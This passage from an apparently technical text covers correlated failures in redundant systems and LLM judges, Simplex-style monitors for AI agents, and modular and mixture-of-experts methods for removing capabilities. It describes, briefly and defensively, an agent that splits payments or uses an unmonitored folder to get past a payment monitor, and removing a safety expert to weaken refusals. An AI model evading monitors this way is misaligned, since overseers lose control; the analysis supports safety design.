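The 3f + 1 rule says how many faults a system can survive, but not how likely it is that more will occur at once. Suppose three modules each give the wrong answer 10% of the time. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each module's failures have a common cause that affects all three, such as a misleading sentence in the input. The common cause occurs 5% of the time and defeats the vote whenever it does. In the remaining 95% of cases, each module fails independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so its total failure rate is still 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

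0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058, or about 5.8%.

| Number of modules | Majority wrong, independent failures | Majority wrong, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Adding modules removes the independent failures but leaves the common-mode failures, so the error rate never falls below 5%.

Common-mode failures are also hard to notice. Suppose two of these modules answer a yes-or-no question and the system raises an alarm when they disagree. If their failures are independent, they are both wrong 1% of the time and disagree 18% of the time. If half the failures are shared, they are both wrong 5.3% of the time but disagree only 9.5% of the time, so an operator who counted alarms would think the second pair was more reliable.

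### Programs that fail together

In the 1980s many engineers hoped that if separate teams each wrote their own version of a program, the versions would fail independently. This method is called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested the idea with students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system from one specification. The students agreed not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

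Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times as often as independence would predict, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. For example, several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one omitted the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They concluded only that the method would be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless, and they warned that their result came from one small application.

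Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had described their work inaccurately. Butler and Finelli of NASA also argued, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, independent failures would coincide about once in 100 million. A million tests would probably show no joint failure even if the true joint failure rate were ten times higher.

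AI coding agents have since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the same screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to ambiguous or especially hard passages in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson had not attributed theirs to the specification.

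Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the method is useful. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, so the other 5,452, roughly a third, must have averaged about 416 failures each, which is more than the average single program. A developer can't tell beforehand which kind of group they have.

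Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured the benefit of voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the improvement that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, but groups written by the same model achieved less than 0.3. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model. Five copies of one model therefore offer less protection than five systems that fail independently.

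### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%, but some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree more often than that. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that progress alone won't make models more independent.

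*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports the same pattern. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because the vote gave the weaker models as much weight as the best one. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote was wrong even though at least one model had the right answer.

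Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used some models' answers to grade other models. The judging models overrated models less accurate than themselves, partly because they marked shared mistakes as correct. In the office, a language model that reviews the planner's payments may approve a fraudulent invoice for the same reason the planner accepted it. A model from another company would be a somewhat better check, unless the two models share an ancestor, because training can pass that ancestor's traits on to both.

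A check that works in a different way may be better still. The rover's monitor used only measured distances, with no neural network or camera input. The office equivalent is a short program that compares the account number on an invoice with one that staff have confirmed by telephone. The program doesn't interpret the rest of the invoice, so persuasive wording there can't change the result.

### Which uses of AI meet the conditions

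A Simplex guarantee depends on a known safe state, a boundary that instruments can measure, and a fallback that can reach the safe state from anywhere inside that boundary. AI systems differ greatly in how many of these they have.

| Use | Safe state | Measurable boundary | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover in a corridor | Standing still | Distance and speed | Brakes |
| Office payments | Money still in the account | Payee, amount and total sent | Staff who pay by hand |
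| Flying an airliner | Steady flight, while the fuel lasts | Height, speed and angle | Simpler autopilot or pilots |
| Urgent medical advice | None, since silence may harm | None agreed | A doctor, if one is free |
| Writing and running new software | Depends on what the software controls | None agreed | Programmers, much more slowly |

On an optimistic view, designers can often create the missing conditions. An overnight hold on bank transfers, for example, creates a recoverable region because transfers can be cancelled until the hold ends, and the system only has to measure time to know whether it is still in that region. The fallback can also be less capable than the main system, since it only has to keep things safe until the main system can return.

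Guarantees of this kind also exist for decisions that involve no physical machine. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys algorithms that use a prediction but limit the damage if it is wrong. In a classic example, a company can rent a server for $1 a day or buy it for $100, but doesn't know how long it will need it. If an AI model predicts a need of at least 100 days, the company rents for 49 days and buys on day 50. If the model predicts less, the company waits until day 200 to buy. The company then pays at most 1.5 times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right, and at most 3 times that cost if it is wrong, however bad the model is. Buying on day 100 without any prediction would limit the ratio to 2, so the company accepts a worse limit overall in return for a better one when the model is right.

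Sceptics can reply that the boundary covers only what the designer chose to measure. Four numbers are enough for the pendulum, but an office assistant can affect too many things to fit on a short list. In case B of the office test, payment orders went out through a shared folder, so a monitor on the payment tool would have shown a total of zero while money left the company's account. The neural networks in the Simplex tests were merely unreliable, whereas a planner under pressure to complete requests may learn to split a large payment into several small ones that each pass the check.

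The fallback can deteriorate too. If staff haven't paid invoices by hand for two years, they may no longer be able to handle a normal day's volume, and the company will hesitate to stop the assistant. When the output is text, such as medical advice, the only monitor able to judge it may be another language model, which would share some of the first one's errors. Zhao and colleagues say that a language model can supply an input to one of their algorithms, but that any guarantee would require a new mathematical model and a new proof. Free text has no standard measure of error on which to base such a proof.

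The optimists' case is stronger when an AI system can act only through a narrow channel that carries numbers, and people have checked that it has no other channel. For example, a company can set a firm limit on how much money its payment tool sends in a day, however unreliable the planner is. The sceptics are more convincing about systems that write code, give advice or persuade people, because nobody yet knows how to measure how close such a system is to causing harm.

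## Language models whose experts can be used or removed separately

The safeguards described so far surround a language model and treat it as a single part. Many language models are themselves divided into sub-networks called experts. If each expert held one skill, an operator could load only the skills a task needs or remove an unwanted one. Experts in ordinary models don't specialize this way, so researchers have tried to train models whose experts do.

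### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which updates each token's list using the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each list separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have far more parameters, the numbers it learns in training, than it uses for any one token.

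A small router in each layer chooses the experts. It multiplies the token's numbers, x, by a table of weights with one row for each expert, which gives every expert a score s. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j).

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each weighted by its probability:

output = Σ p_i·E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts.

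Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and a token's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Expert | Score | Probability | Probability once expert 1 is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.64 | – |
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The layer's output is 0.64·E₁(x) + 0.24·E₂(x). If an operator deletes expert 1 and its row in the router, the layer uses experts 2 and 3 instead and keeps running without an error. Whether the model loses a skill depends on what the remaining experts have learned.

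Routers tend to favour a few experts and leave the rest idle, so developers add a load-balancing loss to the training score:

L = n·Σ f_i·P_i,

where n is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and P_i is the average probability that the router gives it. If every token had the scores above, experts 1 and 2 would receive all the tokens and the loss would be 4 × (0.64 + 0.24) = 3.5. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert would receive half of them, and the loss would be 4 × 4 × (0.5 × 0.25) = 2. The loss rewards even use and takes no account of subject, so a single page of mathematics may end up using nearly every expert.

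### Removing experts from standard models

In a standard model, most experts can be removed with little effect, but a few are needed for everything. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMoE, an open research model in which eight of the 64 experts in each layer process each token. The researchers removed the highest-weighted of those eight in one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight lowered the probability of the correct next token by less than 8% on average. In the last layer, removing two lowered it by 14%, and removing seven lowered it by 35%.

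*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes experts whose removal made two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1, repeat themselves and lose the ability to reason. The paper found the same experts whether the input was ordinary English, Chinese exam questions, mathematics or code, so removing them is a poor way to remove a single skill.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) ranks the experts in a model by how much they contribute to arithmetic. The full model solved 65% of the arithmetic problems. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, about 27% of the total, reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing one of the top experts reduced it by about as much. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero. These figures cover only arithmetic, so they don't show whether removing those 40 experts would also impair many other tasks.

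### EMO: a shared pool of experts for each document

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tried to make experts group by subject during training. Tokens in the same document usually concern the same subject, so they required all the tokens in a document to choose their experts from a shared pool. During training, each layer goes through these steps:

1. The router computes probabilities for every token, as usual.
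2. It averages them over the document and puts the d experts with the highest averages into the pool.
3. It sets the probabilities of all other experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. Each token uses its top k experts from the pool.

If the average probabilities for four experts are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pool has room for two, it contains experts 1 and 2. A token that would otherwise have gone to expert 3 has to use those two, so they learn from the whole document without anyone labeling documents by subject.

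The method needed two adjustments. Developers often compute the load-balancing loss over a few documents at a time, which spreads the tokens of one document across many experts and makes it harder to keep the document to its pool. Wang and colleagues computed the loss over many documents, so that each document could use few experts while the whole collection used them all. They also chose the pool size at random for each document. In a shorter trial with the pool fixed at 32 experts instead, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, when it used 32 experts, but only 33.6% when it used all 128.

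The main model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that is always active. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more in a final stage. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data. With all their experts in place, the two models scored as follows.

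| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues' description of EMO as matching the standard model is fair for the multiple-choice tests but overstates its results on the others. EMO scored 1.8 points lower than the standard model on written answers and solved about a seventh fewer of the mathematics problems.

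They then tested how well EMO works with most of its experts missing. For each subject, they ran some example questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average routing probability, and discarded all but the top ones. Even one example, if it included a few worked questions, was enough to choose a good subset. Keeping 25% of the experts cost about 1 point across the subjects of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and keeping 12.5% cost about 3. The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. EMO's scores, without any further training of the subsets, were:

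| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

These losses are somewhat larger than they look, because MMLU has four options per question and guessing scores 25%. With 32 experts, EMO keeps 97% of its raw score but only 92% of its margin over guessing. It keeps 84% of that margin with 16 experts and 62% with eight. The standard model does much worse. A 15-point loss on MMLU would leave it at about 27%, barely better than guessing. In one example, the models had to work out how much longer Harry slept than his friend, given that Harry slept nine hours and the friend slept two-thirds as long. EMO's eight-expert subset correctly answered three hours, while the standard model's subset printed the number 2005 repeatedly.

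The averages exclude the exams' "other" category, which mixes subjects. In versions trained on less data, EMO's subsets did worse on this category than small models that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch to fit the same memory. A subset that covers one subject should struggle with a mixture, so this result supports their account of how EMO works, but it also limits where a subset is useful.

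The routing patterns support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, EMO's groups had themes such as health or US politics, while the standard model's had themes such as prepositions and definite articles. Developers may also be able to add some of this structure late in training. A standard model trained with document pools only for its final 50 billion tokens lost 3.5 points on MMLU when cut to 32 experts, compared with 1.4 for EMO.

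### Whether removing a subset removes the skill

The EMO experiments show that a well-chosen subset of experts works alone. Wang and colleagues did not test whether removing that subset deletes its skill from the model, and only suggest removal as a future use. An app for children, for example, might switch off the experts associated with gambling, or an operator might restrict access to those associated with biomedical knowledge.

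The results don't show that removing the 32 best experts for biology would stop the model from answering biology questions. The other 96 may be able to answer many of them too, just as an office assistant with two document searches can lose either one and still find files. To find out, an evaluator would have to remove the 32 and score biology separately from the other subjects, as with payments in the office test.

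EMO's training method also gives some reason to expect that parts of a capability will remain after experts are removed. Each pool has to process its documents without help from most of the other experts, so any skill that many kinds of document require has to exist in many pools or in the expert that is always active. Arithmetic, for example, appears in recipes, company accounts and physics papers. Knowledge that appears in only one kind of document may be more concentrated and therefore easier to remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reports removal tests on models whose developers moved hazardous knowledge into particular experts so that it could be removed.

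There is preliminary evidence that developers can repair a subset of experts separately. Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further and put them back in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts did on their own.

### Skills that cross expert boundaries

An expert may also be the wrong unit to remove. Each one contains hundreds of neurons, and Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for skills at that level in six models. They measured a neuron's importance to a domain, such as medicine or code, as

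√(Σ (p·a)²) × ‖w‖,

where the sum runs over all the tokens in a sample of texts from the domain. Here p is the weight the router gives to the neuron's expert, a is the neuron's activation, and ‖w‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron affects the layer's output. A neuron therefore scores highly only if the router often uses its expert, it responds strongly, and its response makes a difference.

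Researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain produced sets of neurons that overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model, while sets for different domains overlapped by 15–24%. Random sets would overlap by about 6%. The models therefore have neurons that specialise by domain, although different domains share several times as many neurons as they would by chance.

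The format of the text mattered as well as the subject. The sets of neurons found using written material and multiple-choice questions on the same subject overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with 61% for two samples of written material and 67% for two samples of multiple-choice questions. A developer who used exam questions to find the neurons for medicine would miss many of those that matter when the model writes medical advice.

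A domain's neurons are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also hold neurons important to other domains. The 10% of experts with the most neurons from a domain held 53–84% of its top 1% of neurons. Removing these experts would damage other domains and still leave part of the intended one behind. This partial concentration helps explain why earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise. The router sends a domain's tokens more often to the experts where its neurons are concentrated, but there is hardly any clear border between domains at the level of whole experts.

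Zhou and colleagues tested the removal of neurons by switching off the top 10% for one domain at a time, then testing the model in that domain. The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the six models, show how much the effect varies.

| Test | Full model | Random 10% removed | Top 10% for written text removed | Top 10% for multiple choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | 98.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 | – |
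| GSM8K (mathematics) | 97.1 | 96.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 84.4 | 82.8 | 76.8 | 37.4 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 65.4 | 60.2 | 52.8 | 52.2 |

Code and mathematics collapsed in all six models, and the random removals show that the number of missing neurons was not the cause. This model could still do the exams in Chinese after the researchers removed the neurons for written Chinese, but not after they removed those for Chinese multiple choice. The remaining score of 52% on PubMedQA is no sign of medical knowledge, because always answering "yes" scores 55.2%.

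Scores can also be misleading when they rise. An older model, Qwen1.5, improved from 14.6% to 46.4% on PubMedQA after losing its neurons for medical multiple-choice questions. Before the removal, it answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and afterwards it mostly answered "yes" or "no". Anyone who tests a removal therefore needs to read some of the answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested each damaged model only on the domain they had removed, so the results don't show how much else it lost, which a developer would also want to know. That loss could be large, because they removed neurons that the domain shares with others as well as neurons specific to it. HumanEval and GSM8K also require a long, coherent answer, so a model that could no longer write one would score zero on both even if it retained the relevant knowledge.

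### When the rankings settle

To switch off certain neurons, a developer must first find them, and further training may change which ones matter. Zhou and colleagues compared rankings of neurons by importance at successive checkpoints, using a correlation that is 1 when the order stays the same and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

During pre-training, when a model learns from general text, the typical correlation between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.94 for OLMoE and 0.84 for OpenMoE, but between the first and last checkpoints it was only 0.34 for OLMoE and 0.45 for OpenMoE. Rankings of whole experts were steadier, with correlations between neighbouring checkpoints of 0.99 for OLMoE and 0.92 for OpenMoE, so a developer who tracked only these rankings would miss much of the change inside the experts.

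In post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended, the typical correlation was above 0.99. Most of the remaining change came in the first step, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, where the correlation was 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for a third model, Instella. Rankings barely changed after that. The checkpoints were unevenly spaced, so the figures compare steps in the developers' schedules rather than equal amounts of training. Still, they suggest that it is better to map a model's neurons after supervised fine-tuning.

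### Experts that data owners can withdraw

Developers can also decide in advance what each expert will learn. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for organisations that want to contribute to a language model without handing over their data. Each organisation starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters. It copies the model's feed-forward networks and trains the copy on its private data, alongside the original networks, which serve as the public expert. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every new expert learns to work with the same fixed components.

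The router is also built in separate pieces. Each owner produces one row of the router's table, starting from an average numerical summary of its documents. The developer stacks these rows to combine the experts and can later remove an expert by deleting it and its row, without retraining.

Shi and colleagues measured what this separation costs, using a public expert and three others trained on mathematics, code and educational text.

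| Model | Average of 8 scores | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, twice the computing power, all the data | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo did slightly better on average than joint training with equal computing power, but it fell 3.7 points short of a model that had trained on all the data together. The gap in code was nearly ten points. When the experts trained without the frozen partner, the average score was only 38.8, little better than the public model alone. Running FlexOlmo with three active experts took 2.5 times as much computing power per answer as running a conventional model.

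In a larger version with eight experts, Shi and colleagues removed the one trained on news. The model became worse at writing news articles, and its performance on other tasks changed little. Removing an expert guarantees that its owner's data no longer influences the model, but the model may keep some of the skill. The public model, which had trained on almost no news, scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full eight-expert model. Removing the mathematics expert would be a better test of whether a skill is lost, because the public model scored 8.2 in mathematics and the full model scored 48.5. A little of the skill would probably remain, since the expert trained on educational text scored 13.6 by itself.

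Contributing an expert also carries some risk for the owner. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten completions of each. They recovered nearly exact text from 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% using the mathematics expert's own model and 0.1% using a model not trained on the data. For sensitive data, they recommend a training method that puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. An owner who later withdraws an expert cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

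### Adding experts after pre-training

In FlexOlmo, each owner's expert continues pre-training on text from one domain. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (*Train Separately, Merge Together*, 2026) tried to extend the approach to post-training and found that freezing the shared layers no longer worked well. They think that learning new behaviour, unlike learning new facts, requires changes to attention and to how the model handles new kinds of token. So their method, BAR, unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage. Afterwards it averages the versions of those layers and trains a new router on a small sample of data.

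They added four experts to a finished 7-billion-parameter model, one at a time.

| Experts added so far | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 31.3 |
| Mathematics | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 | 38.9 |
| + Code | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 | 42.3 |
| + Tool use | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 | 46.5 |
| + Safety | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 49.1 |

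Each expert sharply raised the score in its own domain and changed the other scores much less. The main loss was in chat, where the score fell from 48.9 to 38.7, and chat counts toward the overall score. A single model retrained on everything, including the compute-heavy middle stage of training, scored 50.5 overall, with most of its advantage in code. But every later change to that model would mean training on all the domains again. If each domain takes one unit of work, adding five domains one after another takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units with full retraining and about five with separate experts. Morrison and colleagues also report that developers can upgrade one expert without harming the others.

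The table, read from the bottom up, gives a rough idea of what removing experts would do. Without the safety expert, which learned to refuse harmful requests, the safety score is 74.9 instead of 94.0, while the scores for mathematics, code and tool use are within two points of their final values. Anyone who can download such a model could therefore easily weaken its refusals by leaving that expert out. This makes a removable expert a poor place for a safeguard unless the developer controls the only copy.

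BAR also provides only part of FlexOlmo's guarantee. The averaged layers contain a contribution from every expert's training, so deleting an expert leaves its contribution behind. To remove it, the developer would have to average the layers again without that expert and retrain the router.

### Low-rank adapters

An adapter is a much smaller replaceable part. Low-rank adaptation leaves a model's table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

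W′ = W + B·A.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many. A company could keep one adapter for invoices and another for legal letters, and load either into the same office assistant.

Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, because training changed only the matrices B and A. No experiment with experts in a jointly trained model has achieved this. The restored model keeps every ability it had before the adapter was added, including any ability to write a fraudulent invoice.

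Combining adapters is less predictable. Adding two to the same table gives W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, but neither was trained to work with the other. A router chooses between experts, whereas an adapter affects every token. The closest available measurements come from merging whole models by averaging their weights. In the four-expert comparison by Shi and colleagues, simple averaging scored 39.6, while FlexOlmo scored 47.8. When Morrison and colleagues averaged models that had each been heavily trained in their own domain, the merged model scored 6.5 overall, below the starting model's 31.3. Without that heavy training, averaging scored 36.9.

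Morrison and colleagues explain that such merging assumes each model differs only a little from a common starting point. An adapter usually changes a model much less than full training does, so two adapters should interfere with each other less than those models did, though how much less depends on the pair. An operator can avoid interference by loading one adapter at a time, but then a task that needs both skills has to run in two steps.

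## Confining an unwanted capability to a removable part

Developers can remove an adapter cleanly because they kept its weights separate from the start. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested making bad behaviour removable in a similar way. Developers might deliberately train a system to misbehave in limited ways, so that it develops a module responsible for the misbehaviour, and then set that module's weights to zero. He hoped this might one day remove even a tendency to deceive. Ngo called the idea highly speculative and described the essay series containing it, *Shaping safer goals*, as brainstorming. In his proposal, the module would form by itself and researchers would have to find it. Later methods choose the module's location in advance and direct the learning there.

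### How gradient routing works

Ordinary gradient descent lets every training example change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each example's gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, example z changes weight w by

w ← w − η·m(w, z)·∂L(z)/∂w.

The weight learns from the example as usual if the mask m is 1, and not at all if m is 0. Cloud and colleagues usually mask the signals that pass backwards between layers, rather than the gradient of each weight. The mask doesn't change the network's output, so all the parts still work together during training.

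Suppose a network has two blocks, A and B, and its developers want to be able to remove its knowledge of virology. Let a and b be the blocks' contributions to a virology score with a target of 10, and let the loss be L = ½(10 − a − b)². The gradient is −(10 − a − b) for both blocks. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and no mask, the first step raises a and b from 0 to 1, the second raises them to 1.8, and they level off at 5 each. Deleting B then leaves half the skill. If a mask multiplies the gradient by 0 for A and 1 for B on every virology example, a stays at 0 and b climbs to 10, so deleting B removes the whole skill.

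Now suppose the developers fail to recognise a fraction q of the virology examples. Both blocks learn from those, but only B learns from the recognised ones, so a ends at 10q/(1 + q). The alternative is to filter the data by discarding the recognised examples and training the whole network on the rest. If the network sees the missed examples often enough, it will still learn the whole skill.

| Virology examples missed | Score after routing and deleting B | Score after filtering |
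|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 |
| All | 5 | 10 |

Routing does better because B has already reduced the error that A would otherwise learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The table understates how well filtering can work, since a real network may see too few of the examples the filter missed to learn the whole skill, but routing has also done better than filtering in experiments.

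Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove the subject of forests from a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. Forests came up in a fifth of the stories. They added neurons to the model, routed the forest stories to them and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of the subject than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data, but it also made the model worse at other stories. When every story was labelled, filtering made the subject hardest to restore by retraining.

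In a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed only 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary educational text. A little retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After further retraining on two virology documents, a small, selective effect remained, with the loss 0.18 above its original level on virology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

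### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the rest of the network practises working without the part that developers will delete. They reserve some weights for the target subject and sort the training data into three groups:

- Examples that clearly belong to the target subject update only the reserved weights.
- Examples that clearly don't belong to it run with the reserved weights set to zero, and update only the others.
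- Uncertain examples use and update everything.

They trained their first model, which had 64 million parameters, on stories in English and Spanish. For Spanish, the capability they wanted to remove, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the other weights, they also trained ordinary models on known amounts of Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model did about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although all of these models are tiny.

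In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the capability to remove. They labelled articles using Wikipedia's own topic classifier, which scores each article on each topic, so plenty of biology remained in articles labelled as something else. They compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. In the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strictly filtered model and worse than the weakly filtered one. It needed about 5–6% more computing power to reach the same general performance as a normal model.

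They then retrained each model on biology until it matched a model that had never lost the subject. One of the retrained models had been treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal signals for the target subject and is meant to leave the rest unchanged.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
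| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Unlearning is clearly the weakest of the four. Masking's small lead over weak filtering is less meaningful, because the masked model was slightly worse at everything, and a worse model takes longer to learn. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, and the two recovered the capability similarly in the later stages. This evidence suggests that masking resists retraining about as well as filtering does, and that its main advantage is tolerating bad labels.

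### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended routing to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has a large core network and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. An operator can switch on any combination of modules, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. A laboratory could give virologists one version and the public another.

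To measure how much knowledge of a subject remained after removal, Roland and colleagues found the point in a normal model's training when it had the same loss on that subject. A score of 0.6 on virology, for example, means that the model predicts virology papers as well as a normal model did 60% of the way through training. When every document had a label, their 800-million-parameter model scored about the same as separate models trained on filtered data, using a fifth of the computing power, and it resisted a short attempt at retraining about as well. When half the training data had no labels, the removed subjects scored 0.60 with the modules and 0.85 with filtering.

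Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the core is supposed to keep, so even 0.60 may not mean the removal was poor. Roland and colleagues suspect that removal worked better in larger models because more of those models' improvement on a subject comes from knowledge specific to it. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes and didn't test whether the separation survives post-training.

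### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to start before the model has learned anything, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* describes one for a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. In each layer, developers find the experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does, and add copies of them. They also weaken the originals so that they compete less with the copies. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies and ordinary text updates only the old experts, while the attention layers stay frozen. The developers then delete the copies.

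In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, this deletion lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Some of the hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and the frozen layers, so the deletion still has to be followed by a light round of RMU.

The treated model then went through 250 million tokens of ordinary further training. Its accuracy in hazardous biology rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%. But in this method the developers reattach the new experts during further training, so that returning knowledge can collect in them, and delete them again before release. Someone who downloads the public model and trains it on hazardous text has no reason to follow this procedure. The result is therefore encouraging for developers who want to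 keep improving a model, but it is weaker evidence that the method would withstand a deliberate attack.

### Comparison with better filtering

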